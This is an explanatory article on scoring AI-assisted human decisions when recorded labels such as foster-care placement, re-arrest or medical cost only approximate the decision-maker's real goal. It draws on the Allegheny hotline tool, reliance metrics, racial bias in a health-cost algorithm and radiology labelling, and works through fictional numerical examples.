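# Measuring the quality of AI-assisted human decisions when labels are proxies for the real goal

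## How is an AI-assisted decision usually scored?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees a prediction or recommendation from software and then makes the final decision. Judges setting bail, doctors reading scans and social workers answering child-abuse hotlines use such software, which researchers call a decision support tool. To find out how well people decide with a tool, researchers usually compare each decision with a recorded outcome and count a match as correct. This works well when the record captures what the decision-maker wanted to achieve. But many records capture only something close to it, such as an arrest in place of a crime or a medical bill in place of an illness, so a good decision can count as an error.

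### A hotline, its score and its label

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. Its child-welfare office takes calls about suspected abuse or neglect. For calls classed as general protective service referrals, the law lets staff choose between sending an investigator and dismissing the report. While deciding, the hotline worker sees a score from 1 to 20, which the tool calculates from records the county already holds, such as child-welfare, jail and juvenile-probation files.

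*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool's second version, which was trained on past referrals to predict whether a child would enter a court-ordered placement outside the home, such as foster care, within two years. Each point on its 20-point scale covers five percent of referrals, so a child who scores 20 is in the five percent with the highest predicted chance of placement. If a call concerns several children, the worker sees the highest score among them. Under the 2019 rules, a score above 17 on a referral with a child aged 16 or younger made investigation the default, and a supervisor who disagreed had to document the reason. For 72% of referrals, the worker saw the score with no recommendation.

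Three quantities describe any such decision:

| Symbol | Meaning | On the hotline |
|---|---|---|
| D | The human decision | 1 if the worker sends an investigator, 0 if not |
| Y | The label: the recorded outcome that developers train the tool to predict and that evaluators score decisions against | 1 if the child enters placement within two years, 0 if not |
| Y* | The target outcome: what the decision-maker cares about, which often goes unrecorded | 1 if the child faces serious abuse or neglect, 0 if not |

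Allegheny County has described the score in two ways. Its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page describes it as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is the target outcome. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes it as the probability of safety issues so significant that a judge will order the child's removal from home, which is the label.

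A proxy label stands in for a target outcome and matches it only in part. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that true rates of maltreatment are "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine", so they use a proxy and predict what the child-protection system records. The first version of their tool also included a second model that predicted a different proxy, whether someone would report the child again. They dropped that model partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute with frequent calls about the same issue.

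Measured accuracy is the share of decisions for which D = Y, and target accuracy is the share for which D = Y*. An evaluator can calculate measured accuracy from case files, but not target accuracy, because the files do not contain Y*.

Measured accuracy also depends on which label the evaluator picks. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) judged the hotline's accuracy by whether further action followed an investigation and, for children whose cases were not investigated, whether two months passed without a new referral. If an investigator visits a family and the county opens a case but the child stays at home, the decision to investigate counts as correct by this measure but as an error when placement is the label.

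### The two-step experiment

Accuracy alone does not show what the tool contributed. A worker who agrees with good advice may have learned from it or already held the same view. Many laboratory studies therefore collect two answers for every case. The participant decides alone, sees the advice, and then decides again. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the design comes from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives a suggestion from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it.

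Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, supplied a scoring scheme that many later studies use. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, because nobody can observe reliance when the two already agree. For a yes-or-no decision, four results remain, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, also use:

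- Correct AI reliance: the first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and the person switches.
- Incorrect self-reliance: the first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and the person keeps the first answer. This is a form of under-reliance.
- Correct self-reliance: the first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the person keeps the first answer.
- Over-reliance: the first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the person switches.

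Two ratios summarise them:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Both run from 0 to 1. A person who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

To apply the scheme to the hotline, an analyst must first turn the score into advice, for example by treating scores of 18 or more as "investigate" and anything lower as "do not investigate". Suppose hotline workers then handle 100 old referrals in two steps, and the analyst uses the placement record to mark each answer right or wrong. All the figures are fictional.

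| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Not counted | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not counted | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 4 |

On 24 referrals, the workers were initially wrong and the tool was right. They switched to the tool's answer on 15 of these, so RAIR is 15/24, or 62.5%. On 16 referrals, they were initially right and the tool was wrong. They kept their own answer on 12 of these, so RSR is 12/16, or 75%.

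An analyst without the workers' first answers would calculate a higher over-reliance rate from the same decisions. The tool gave wrong advice on 26 referrals, and the workers' final answer matched it on 14 of them, a rate of 54%. But on 10 of those 14, the workers had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. Excluding these 10, as the two-step count does, leaves four cases of over-reliance in 16 opportunities, or 25%.

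### When the pair beats both of its members

Complementary performance means that the person and the tool together score higher than either does alone. In the fictional table, the workers alone are right on 66 referrals, the tool alone on 74, and the pair on 77, so the pair achieves complementary performance. The four categories give the same result. The pair beats the tool when there are more cases of correct than incorrect self-reliance (12 against 9), and it beats the unaided workers when there are more cases of correct AI reliance than over-reliance (15 against 4). Both rules assume that nobody changes an answer that the tool already agreed with.

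Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the tool together reach complementary performance. More commonly, "appropriate reliance" refers to single cases and means following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Their own experiment shows why the two ratios need to be read together. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with 16 reviews each. The tool had an accuracy of 86%, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Among participants who saw the plain advice, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. This means that when the tool contradicted them, people kept their first answer about 70% of the time if it was wrong and about 72% of the time if it was right. They seem mostly to have stayed with their first answer in either case. The RSR is therefore doubtful evidence that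 people could recognise bad advice, which is how the researchers interpreted it.

A second group also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the prediction. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.9%, but their RSR, at 69.5%, did not differ significantly from the first group's. Neither group reached complementary performance.

The two-step design may have added to this stubbornness. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people can become anchored to an answer they have already committed to, and that some workplaces could not or would not collect two answers. They regard the ratios as an approximation of how people behave in practice.

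### What studies record now

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 8 under-reliance. Some also counted how often people agreed with the tool or switched to its answer, which shows how much the tool influenced them but not whether that influence was for the better. Twenty of the 22 used a design with two or more steps, and 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers.

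Researchers still have no agreed way to combine the figures for reliance on good and bad advice. Some report the two separately, while others add them, divide one by the other, or plot them as two dimensions, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. Numerical estimates need a different rule because a person can move part of the way towards the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts any movement in that direction as reliance.

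Recent experiments still sort cases by whether the advice was correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but the paper warns against taking this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct from incorrect advice.

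*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. Participants who saw the AI's answer with an AI-written explanation agreed with it on 89.2% of the questions it got right and answered correctly on 47.5% of those it got wrong. Weighted by the 60/40 split, their overall accuracy was 72.5%, well above the AI's own. The study had no unaided group, so it shows that people with the AI did better than the AI alone, but not whether they did better than people working alone.

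Raees and Papangelis classify the experiments by metrics, participants, tasks and the realism of the AI, but not by how well the answer key matches the purpose of the task. Classifying them this way would add little for many of the tasks they list, such as identifying birds or solving mazes. It would add a good deal for loan approval and predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which are also on the list.

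### Fact-checking compared with the hotline

In fact-checking, the label is close to the real goal. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked online participants to classify statements as true or false. GPT-4o, a leading model when they ran the experiment in 2024, supplied a probability that each statement was true. The statements and labels came from FEVEROUS, a database in which one group of annotators wrote statements based on Wikipedia and another group checked them against the evidence there.

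People working alone classified 68.9% of statements correctly. People who saw the AI's probability reached 72.3%, slightly below the 73.3% the AI reached alone, so ordinary assistance did not produce complementary performance. Dividing the labour did produce it, with accuracy rising to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases on which it was confident and people decided the others after seeing its probability. However, the authors estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best division of labour would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

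These percentages are measured accuracy, and in this case there is some evidence of how well they reflect target accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues checked the labels on 50 randomly chosen statements. They disagreed with three labels and found too little information to judge another three. Anyone can repeat this check to judge how imperfect the labels are.

The authors describe fact-checking as representative of other yes-or-no tasks, including bail decisions and medical diagnosis. It does share their form, as does the hotline task: each involves a case, a predicted probability and a choice between two options. But the hotline has no comparable record of correct answers. A statement about a Wikipedia article is true or false whatever the participant answers, whereas an evaluator who draws 50 old referrals cannot look up which of the children were in serious danger. The files show whether a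 court ordered a placement, which depends partly on what investigators and judges did after the call.

Measured accuracy, RAIR, RSR and complementary performance all require someone to mark answers as right or wrong, and every study described here uses Y to do this. Treating the results as a measure of decision quality therefore assumes that Y = Y*. In the fictional table, incorrect self-reliance covers nine referrals where the workers rejected advice that matched the placement record. Those nine rejections were mistakes only if the placement record correctly identifies which children were in danger.

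## Why can a label differ from what the decision-maker is trying to achieve?

A child reported to the Allegheny hotline can be in serious danger when the call comes in and still not enter foster care within two years. This may be because nobody investigated, or because an investigator visited and arranged help that made the home safe. The placement record is 0 in both cases, but an evaluator would need different evidence to correct each one.

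In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a causal diagram of how a tool's training data are produced to set out the possible reasons a label differs from the decision-maker's goal. They call any systematic difference between the target outcome (Y*) and the label that stands in for it (Y) "target variable bias".

### How the data come about

Besides the decision (D), the label and the target outcome, the diagram contains two kinds of information. X is the case data that the tool uses, such as the jail and child-welfare records behind the hotline score. Z is information that only the person has, such as what a caller says on the phone. Arrows stand for causes:

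- X influences both the tool's prediction and the person's decision, while Z influences only the person's decision.
- The decision can influence both Y* and Y. An investigation may make a child safer, and it may also begin the court case that ends in a placement.
- Y* influences Y through whatever process produces the record.

X and Z are also connected to the outcomes, but the causal direction varies. For example, a patient's medical history may contribute to a disease, or the disease may explain the entries in the history.

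A measurement model is an explicit assumption about how the recorded data relate to the target outcome. Developers who train a tool directly on a label in effect assume the simplest model, Y = Y*, where the label Y equals the target outcome Y*. They cannot test this assumption with the usual check of predictions on held-out data, because those data contain Y but not Y*. A tool could therefore predict placement almost perfectly and still predict danger poorly.

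### Five sources of bias

Outcome measurement error is a systematic gap between what happened and what someone recorded. A court that wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime usually has data only on re-arrest. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) points out that police miss some crimes and make some unwarranted arrests. If police also arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the size of the error depends on the defendant's race.

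An intervention effect is the change a decision causes in the outcome. Suppose a hotline worker sends an investigator, the family gets support, and this prevents abuse that would otherwise have happened. The child stays at home, so the investigation counts as a mistake under the placement label, even though it prevented the abuse. The label may correctly describe the child's later life, but the worker needed to know what would happen if nobody investigated. The hotline tool's developers also wanted to estimate this "latent risk", but the records cover only what happened after the county had acted. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that tools built on such records underestimate the risk for high-risk people who would respond best to help.

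Selective labels exist only for cases decided one way. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a court date or been re-arrested if released. An evaluator can check some of the judge's releases against the record, but none of the detentions.

Selection bias arises when X or Z influenced past decisions, so that cases with an informative label differ from cases without one. If judges released defendants by tossing a coin, half of the labels would be missing, but the released defendants would be a fair sample of everyone who came to court. In practice, judges choose whom to release, and they have released members of some groups less often than others. Models that predict re-arrest perform worse for groups to which courts have historically denied bail, according to research that Guerdan and colleagues cite.

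Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influences both the decision and the outcome. Suppose an emergency doctor treats patients whose electrocardiograms look worrying, but the tool's database does not include the electrocardiograms. A treated patient and an untreated patient may then have identical records, even though the treated patient was more ill to begin with. Comparing their outcomes would confuse the effect of the treatment with the severity of the illness. Adjusting for X does not solve this, because the electrocardiogram is not in X.

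### When the decision cannot affect the outcome

Only outcome measurement error can arise without an arrow from the decision to the outcome. Suppose people in an experiment guess the sale prices of houses. A guess does not change the price, so it has no intervention effect. Every house in the data has a recorded price, so the labels are not selective. Earlier decisions of the same kind did not determine which prices exist, so they cannot cause selection bias. Confounding is not a problem because there is no effect of a decision to estimate. A badly drawn sample of houses could still produce a poor model, but that problem can affect any dataset.

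Even without the other four problems, a label can contain measurement error. A sale price may differ from what a house is worth to a particular buyer. When developers ask people to rate online comments for toxicity, the ratings depend on who the raters are and what instructions they follow. Measurement error is also the relevant problem in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, so re-checking 50 of its labels was especially informative. On the hotline, re-reading the placement records would not fix the other four problems.

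Using old cases in a laboratory does not remove these problems either. A participant who predicts re-arrest from a ten-year-old court file cannot affect the defendant, but the original judge already did. Guerdan and colleagues make this point about an experiment on re-arrest and loan default, whose labels came from defendants judges had released and applicants lenders had approved.

### Mismeasured outcomes, omitted payoffs and missing information

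Risk assessment tools often rate young defendants as high risk because youth predicts re-arrest. Judges sometimes release these defendants anyway because they consider young people less culpable. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu observe that an evaluation based on re-arrest would count such a release as under-reliance on the tool, and that someone might then redesign the tool to discourage such releases.

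The judge in this example may accept the prediction completely and still weigh the defendant's culpability. Culpability is an omitted payoff, which is something the decision-maker rightly weighs but the label leaves out. The defendant's liberty is another. Researchers do not use the term consistently, and some also apply it to errors in the label itself. The distinction between the two matters because better records would not correct for an omitted payoff. Even a complete list of the crimes a defendant went on to commit would not show how detention harmed that person.

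The definition includes the word "rightly" because the label also leaves out a judge's prejudice. Before excusing an override on the grounds that the judge considered something the label leaves out, an evaluator needs a reason from outside the data, such as a law that requires judges to consider a defendant's age.

A label can still be a good measure of the goal when the tool lacks information that the person has. In one of the house-price experiments that Guerdan and colleagues discuss, researchers showed participants eight features of each house but withheld three of them from the model. The sale price was still as good a label, so a participant who used a withheld feature to correct the model came closer to the recorded price and earned a better score. Such information can help a person and a tool achieve complementary performance. It undermines the label only when it also shaped past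 decisions that affected the recorded outcomes, as the electrocardiogram did.

A thought experiment called the Oracle Test helps distinguish these problems. In it, we suppose that a tool can predict the label perfectly and ask which concerns would remain. It also helps to ask which would remain if the label were perfect but the tool's predictions were not. The answers for bail are as follows.

| Problem | Example | Remains if the tool predicts re-arrest perfectly? | Remains if the label records every new crime correctly? |
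|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasured outcome | A released defendant commits a crime and police never find out | Yes | No |
| Omitted payoff | Detention takes away the defendant's liberty | Yes | Yes |
| Information the tool lacks | The judge hears in court that the defendant has found a job | No | Yes |

A single override can involve more than one of these. Hotline workers in Allegheny County reported rejecting the score partly because it predicts placement within two years, while they are concerned with a child's safety in the near term. That is a complaint about the label, but they also hear the call, which the tool does not use. A disagreement in the case files could therefore come from the label or from what the worker heard.

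### Medical cost as a label for medical need

Most examples of a bad label are hard to quantify because nobody has recorded the target outcome. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, however, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained a commercial tool's scores, the data behind them, and separate medical records showing how ill the patients were.

American health systems use such tools to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, these tools assess about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment, and doctors were prompted to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th. The tool predicted each patient's total medical spending in the next year from one year's insurance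 claims, and did not use the patient's race.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, using records from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill, and whether their subsequent care cost the same.

Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, so an evaluator who looked only at the label, cost, would have found little wrong. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

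The two findings are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients all contribute to this gap. A tool that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' need for care.

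To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same data, each with a different label, and examined the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

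| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict reasonably well by ordinary standards. The choice of label changed predictive performance by a few percentage points, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

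The cost label has some justification, because saving money was one purpose of the programmes. An industry evaluation also judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. If saving money were the only purpose, cost would be close to the target outcome and the tool would have worked as intended. But Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the programmes do not reduce every kind of spending. They work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

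Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too. A condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may be more ill than they seem. However, the laboratory results make it unlikely that this explains the racial gap. More fundamentally, a programme should go to the people who would benefit most from it. Health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest needs, and the study adopts that assumption without testing it.

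Doctors had the final say on many patients, but they did little to offset the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the P value for this difference is 0.83, so the data are also consistent with no correction. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have produced 26.9%. Scoring the doctors' decisions against future cost would have penalised them for choosing a very ill patient who went on to have low bills.

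The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Labels made by experts

In medicine, the label is often an expert's opinion. Developers call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth". According to *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (2026), the term has been used in remote sensing since the 1960s, and one definition there is direct measurement at ground level, as opposed to interpretation of data obtained from a distance. A radiologist's reading of a scan would not meet that definition, because it is an interpretation.

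For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months observing how managers, most of them practising radiologists, evaluated five AI tools in the radiology department of a large American hospital. All five tools had strong published results, mostly reported as AUC. AUC measures how well a tool separates positive from negative cases, and a perfect score is 1. A tool that judged bone age from X-rays of children's hands had an AUC of 0.989. A mammogram tool scored 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists. But none of the five met expectations in the hospital's own pilot studies.

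The managers looked for an explanation in the labels, which the developers of the bone-age tool had produced by averaging the readings of three paediatric radiologists. One manager asked, "The standard we use is the radiologists' read, but is the radiologist right?" Radiologists use different reference atlases for bone age, disagree with one another, and sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings. Further tests can do little to settle whether a reading is correct.

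Disagreement of this kind is a reliability problem, because the label depends on who made it and when. Averaging several readings reduces it. A validity problem is harder to fix, because the experts may all be wrong in the same direction, which makes their average wrong too. Only this shared error is target variable bias in the strict sense, but either problem can cause a sound decision to be recorded as a mistake.

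Experts may also produce labels under worse conditions than they normally work in. Radiologists who labelled mammograms for one tool did not see the patients' earlier images, because the study's designers wanted people and software to work from the same input. Radiologists normally always compare new images with earlier ones, and their profession regards skipping this step as malpractice. A radiologist who notices a change since last year's scan could therefore be right to disagree with the label.

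The pilots are weaker evidence against the tools than they first appear. The hospital generally took its labels from one or two of its own radiologists, even for most of the breast cancer cases, where biopsies or long-term follow-up would have been more accurate but more expensive. When a tool and a label disagreed, either could have been wrong, or the hospital and the developers could have been following different standards. Some failures were still obvious, such as when the brain tumour tool marked part of a patient's scalp as tumour.

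The right label also depends on the purpose of the decision. One tool sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal so that radiologists could read urgent cases first. For their pilot, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from abnormal to normal, presumably because an enlarged heart was not usually urgent. This changed how many cases moved up the queue.

### How often experiments examine these problems

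Guerdan and colleagues also checked whether experiments on AI-assisted decisions account for these problems. They started from an existing review of studies published between 2018 and 2021, added work from 2022 and some recent preprints, and kept the 72 studies in which people made decisions with the help of a prediction. Of these, 66 (92%) assumed that the label equals the target outcome, that the person and the tool have the same information, and that decisions do not affect outcomes.

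Of the other six, two gave participants information that the model lacked, one dealt with measurement error in ratings of toxic comments, one with selection bias in hiring, and two with omitted payoffs in court decisions. None manipulated an intervention effect or studied several problems together. No experiment had tested how to separate justified doubts about a tool with the wrong target from a general dislike of algorithms.

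The 66 studies that make up the 92% may still have reached correct conclusions. For example, one asked people to estimate the number of jellybeans in a picture, and all three assumptions are reasonable for that task. Applying its results to a hotline or a court is risky because the assumptions are not reasonable there.

Two later reviews do not repeat this count. Raees and Papangelis, whose searches ran to December 2025, did not assess the labels. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, looked for a different fault in 46 studies. They found that only 10 of the 39 studies that drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions had given participants enough information to work out the best decision, including how the researchers would score them.

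Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers should compare a choice with the best one available given the information at hand, rather than with how things turned out. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast is bad has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. This standard avoids penalising people for bad luck, but it still requires a known correct outcome for every case. An experiment could fully meet the standard and still use foster-care placement as the correct outcome for a child in danger.

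## How does an imperfect label distort the scores?

An imperfect label does not always mislead. If a clerk mistyped one placement record in ten at random, every hotline worker's measured accuracy would change, but the better workers would still tend to score higher. Errors that follow a pattern cause larger problems, especially if the tool has learnt that pattern.

### Random errors

Let e be the share of cases in which the label is wrong, so that Y ≠ Y*. Suppose these errors are random, so the label is as likely to be wrong on a case the worker judged well as on one the worker judged badly. When there are only two possible answers, a decision can match the label in two ways. Either both are right, or both are wrong. If A is the worker's target accuracy, the two shares are A(1 − e) and (1 − A)e, and together they give:

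Measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × target accuracy

When the label error rate e is 10%, a worker whose target accuracy is 90% scores 82%, and one whose target accuracy is 80% scores 74%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, so a study needs more cases to detect it, but the ranking stays the same. Even a perfect worker would score only 90%. As e approaches one half, all scores move towards 50%, and above one half the ranking reverses.

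An evaluator who knows e can solve the formula for the target accuracy, as statistical corrections for label error do. But this works only if the errors are random, and errors in human labels often are not. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each human label as partly a product of "structured cognitive, contextual, and social factors". The medical cost label's errors were also systematic, since it understated the needs of Black patients in particular.

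### Unequal error rates

Many labels are wrong more often in one direction than the other. Re-arrest records, for example, may miss a large share of crimes but wrongly implicate few innocent people.

In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved that a perfect classifier still achieves the highest possible measured accuracy, 1 − e, on labels like this. They also proved that any classifier whose score approaches that maximum approaches perfect target accuracy. Both results assume that the chance of a label error depends only on the true answer, and that the correct label is always more likely than any particular wrong one.

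However, the ranking can change below the maximum. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 referrals involve a child in serious danger. The placement label misses 40% of these and wrongly marks 10% of the other 800, but its errors are otherwise random. Two fictional workers, Ana and Ben, decide which families to investigate.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Children in danger, investigated | 160 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
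| Other children, investigated | 60 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Target accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Expected measured accuracy | 78.4% | 80.4% |

Ana is more accurate, but Ben scores higher because this scoring favours workers who investigate less. When a child is in danger, the decision to investigate matches the label 60% of the time and the decision not to investigate matches it 40% of the time, so investigating adds only 0.2 expected matches. Investigating a child who is not in danger reduces expected matches by 0.8.

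Chen and colleagues also give a lower limit on target accuracy for any given score. In this example, the limit is 72% for Ana and 82% for Ben, so we still can't tell who is better.

Balanced accuracy can restore the correct order. It averages the share of positive cases a person gets right and the share of negative cases they get right. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) explains that the ordinary error rate is not robust when the label's error rates differ between classes, but a classifier can still be optimised for balanced error. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with first showing this in 2015, for both balanced error and AUC.

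Ana's balanced accuracy is 68% against the label and 86% against the target outcome. Ben's is 62% and 74%, so Ana scores higher on both. But balanced accuracy also changes how much each kind of error counts. With 200 children in danger and 800 others, one missed child counts as much as four unnecessary investigations, and a county may or may not agree with that weighting.

### When the tool has learnt the label's errors

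These results assume that, once the true answer is known, nothing else about a case helps predict whether its label is wrong. A tool trained on the label can break this assumption. If courts were quicker to remove children from families already known to several agencies, even when the danger was no greater, a model trained on placements would give those families higher scores. The model would then make mistakes on the same cases where the label is wrong.

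A second invented example uses a label with the same error rates. Of 1,000 cases, 200 have the target outcome. The label correctly marks 120 of these and wrongly marks 80 of the other 800. The tool predicts the label perfectly.

| In danger? | Label and tool | Cases | Worker investigates | Worker matches the label | Worker matches the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 120 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
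| Yes | No | 80 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| No | Yes | 80 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| No | No | 720 | 70 | 650 | 650 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 760 | 880 |

The tool has a measured accuracy of 100% and a target accuracy of 84%, while the worker has 76% and 88%. An evaluator with only the label would conclude that the worker makes the decisions much worse, even though the worker is more accurate than the tool on the target.

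The worker and the tool disagree on 240 cases. Because the tool always matches the label, all 240 count as under-reliance. But the worker is right in 140 of them, where the label is wrong about 70 children who are in danger and 70 who are not. The worker is wrong in the other 100, ignoring 30 children in danger whom the tool identified and investigating 70 who are not in danger.

These scores cannot show over-reliance because the tool is never wrong by its own label. But the worker agrees with the tool on 20 cases that both get wrong when judged by the real goal. A worker who copied the tool every time would score 100%. Raees and Papangelis warn that people can achieve good results with an accurate system merely by complying with it, but here the results would only appear good.

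A more general formula shows where the distortion comes from. Let b be the share of cases in which the decision and the label are both wrong. Then:

Measured accuracy = target accuracy − e + 2b

The decision is right in a share A of cases. The label is wrong in a share e, and both are wrong in a share b, so the decision is right and the label wrong in e − b. That leaves A − e + b where both are right. Adding the cases where both are wrong gives the formula, A − e + 2b. In this example, e is 16%. The worker and the label are both wrong in 2% of cases, so the worker scores 88 − 16 + 4 = 76%. The tool is wrong in the same 16% of cases as the label, so it scores 84 − 16 + 32 = 100%.

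If the label's errors had been random, the worker would have scored 75.8% and the tool 73.1%. The worker's actual score is very close to 75.8%, so nearly all of the distortion is in the tool's score. Balanced accuracy does not correct this distortion. The tool's balanced accuracy is 100% against the label but 75% against the target outcome, while the worker's is 66% against the label and 85% against the target outcome.

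The same problem affects other fields that use imperfect reference data. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) explains that a classifier commonly looks worse than it is when its errors are independent of the reference's errors, and better than it is when the two are strongly correlated. In one of the paper's simulations, the classifier was no better than a coin toss, and the reference was wrong on 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. By the formula above, the classifier's measured accuracy would be 80%. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) warns that an imperfect reference can bias comparisons between two medical tests as well as the estimate for each one.

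Dentistry provides a real example. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews tools that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. One commercial tool had a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with people's readings of the same images, but 47.9% when compared with blinded readings of three-dimensional scans.

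Ordinary dental X-rays do not show many of these lesions. In a study of human cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray found 27% of the disease that tissue samples confirmed, while readers of three-dimensional scans found 89%. A tool and a person using the same X-ray can therefore miss the same lesions and appear to confirm each other. The two sensitivity figures come from separate evaluations, so differences between the patients or images may explain part of the gap. The design is common, though. In 34 of the 44 studies in the review, the label came from the same image the tool used or had an unclear origin.

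### Right and wrong verdicts

Guerdan and colleagues (2022) draw three overlapping circles, one each for the cases where Y*, Y and D equal 1. The circles form seven regions, R1 to R7, and an eighth group, where all three equal 0, lies outside them. The table applies this diagram to the worker in the example.

| Region | Y* | Y | D | Verdict by the label | Verdict by the target | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
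| R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Correct | Error | 10 |
| R2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Error | Error | 30 |
| R3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Correct | Correct | 90 |
| R4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Error | Correct | 70 |
| R6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Correct | Error | 10 |
| R5 or R7: label only | 0 | 1 | 0 | Error | Correct | 70 |
| R5 or R7: worker only | 0 | 0 | 1 | Error | Error | 70 |
| Outside the circles | 0 | 0 | 0 | Correct | Correct | 650 |

R4 is the clearest case of an unfair verdict. The worker recognises that a child is in danger, but the evaluator records under-reliance because the label is 0. The worker also gets no credit, though they deserve it, for leaving alone a family whose label is 1 although no child there is in danger.

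R1 and R6 contain mistakes that look like correct decisions. In R1, a child is in danger, but nobody investigates, no placement follows, and the decision looks correct in the file. In R6, the worker, the tool and the label all agree, but they are wrong because the child is not in danger. Reviewing only the cases where the worker and the tool disagreed would miss both mistakes.

Decisions that count as errors under the label are sometimes real mistakes. In R2, the worker ignores a child whom the tool correctly identified. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that encouraging people to trust the tool may help in such cases.

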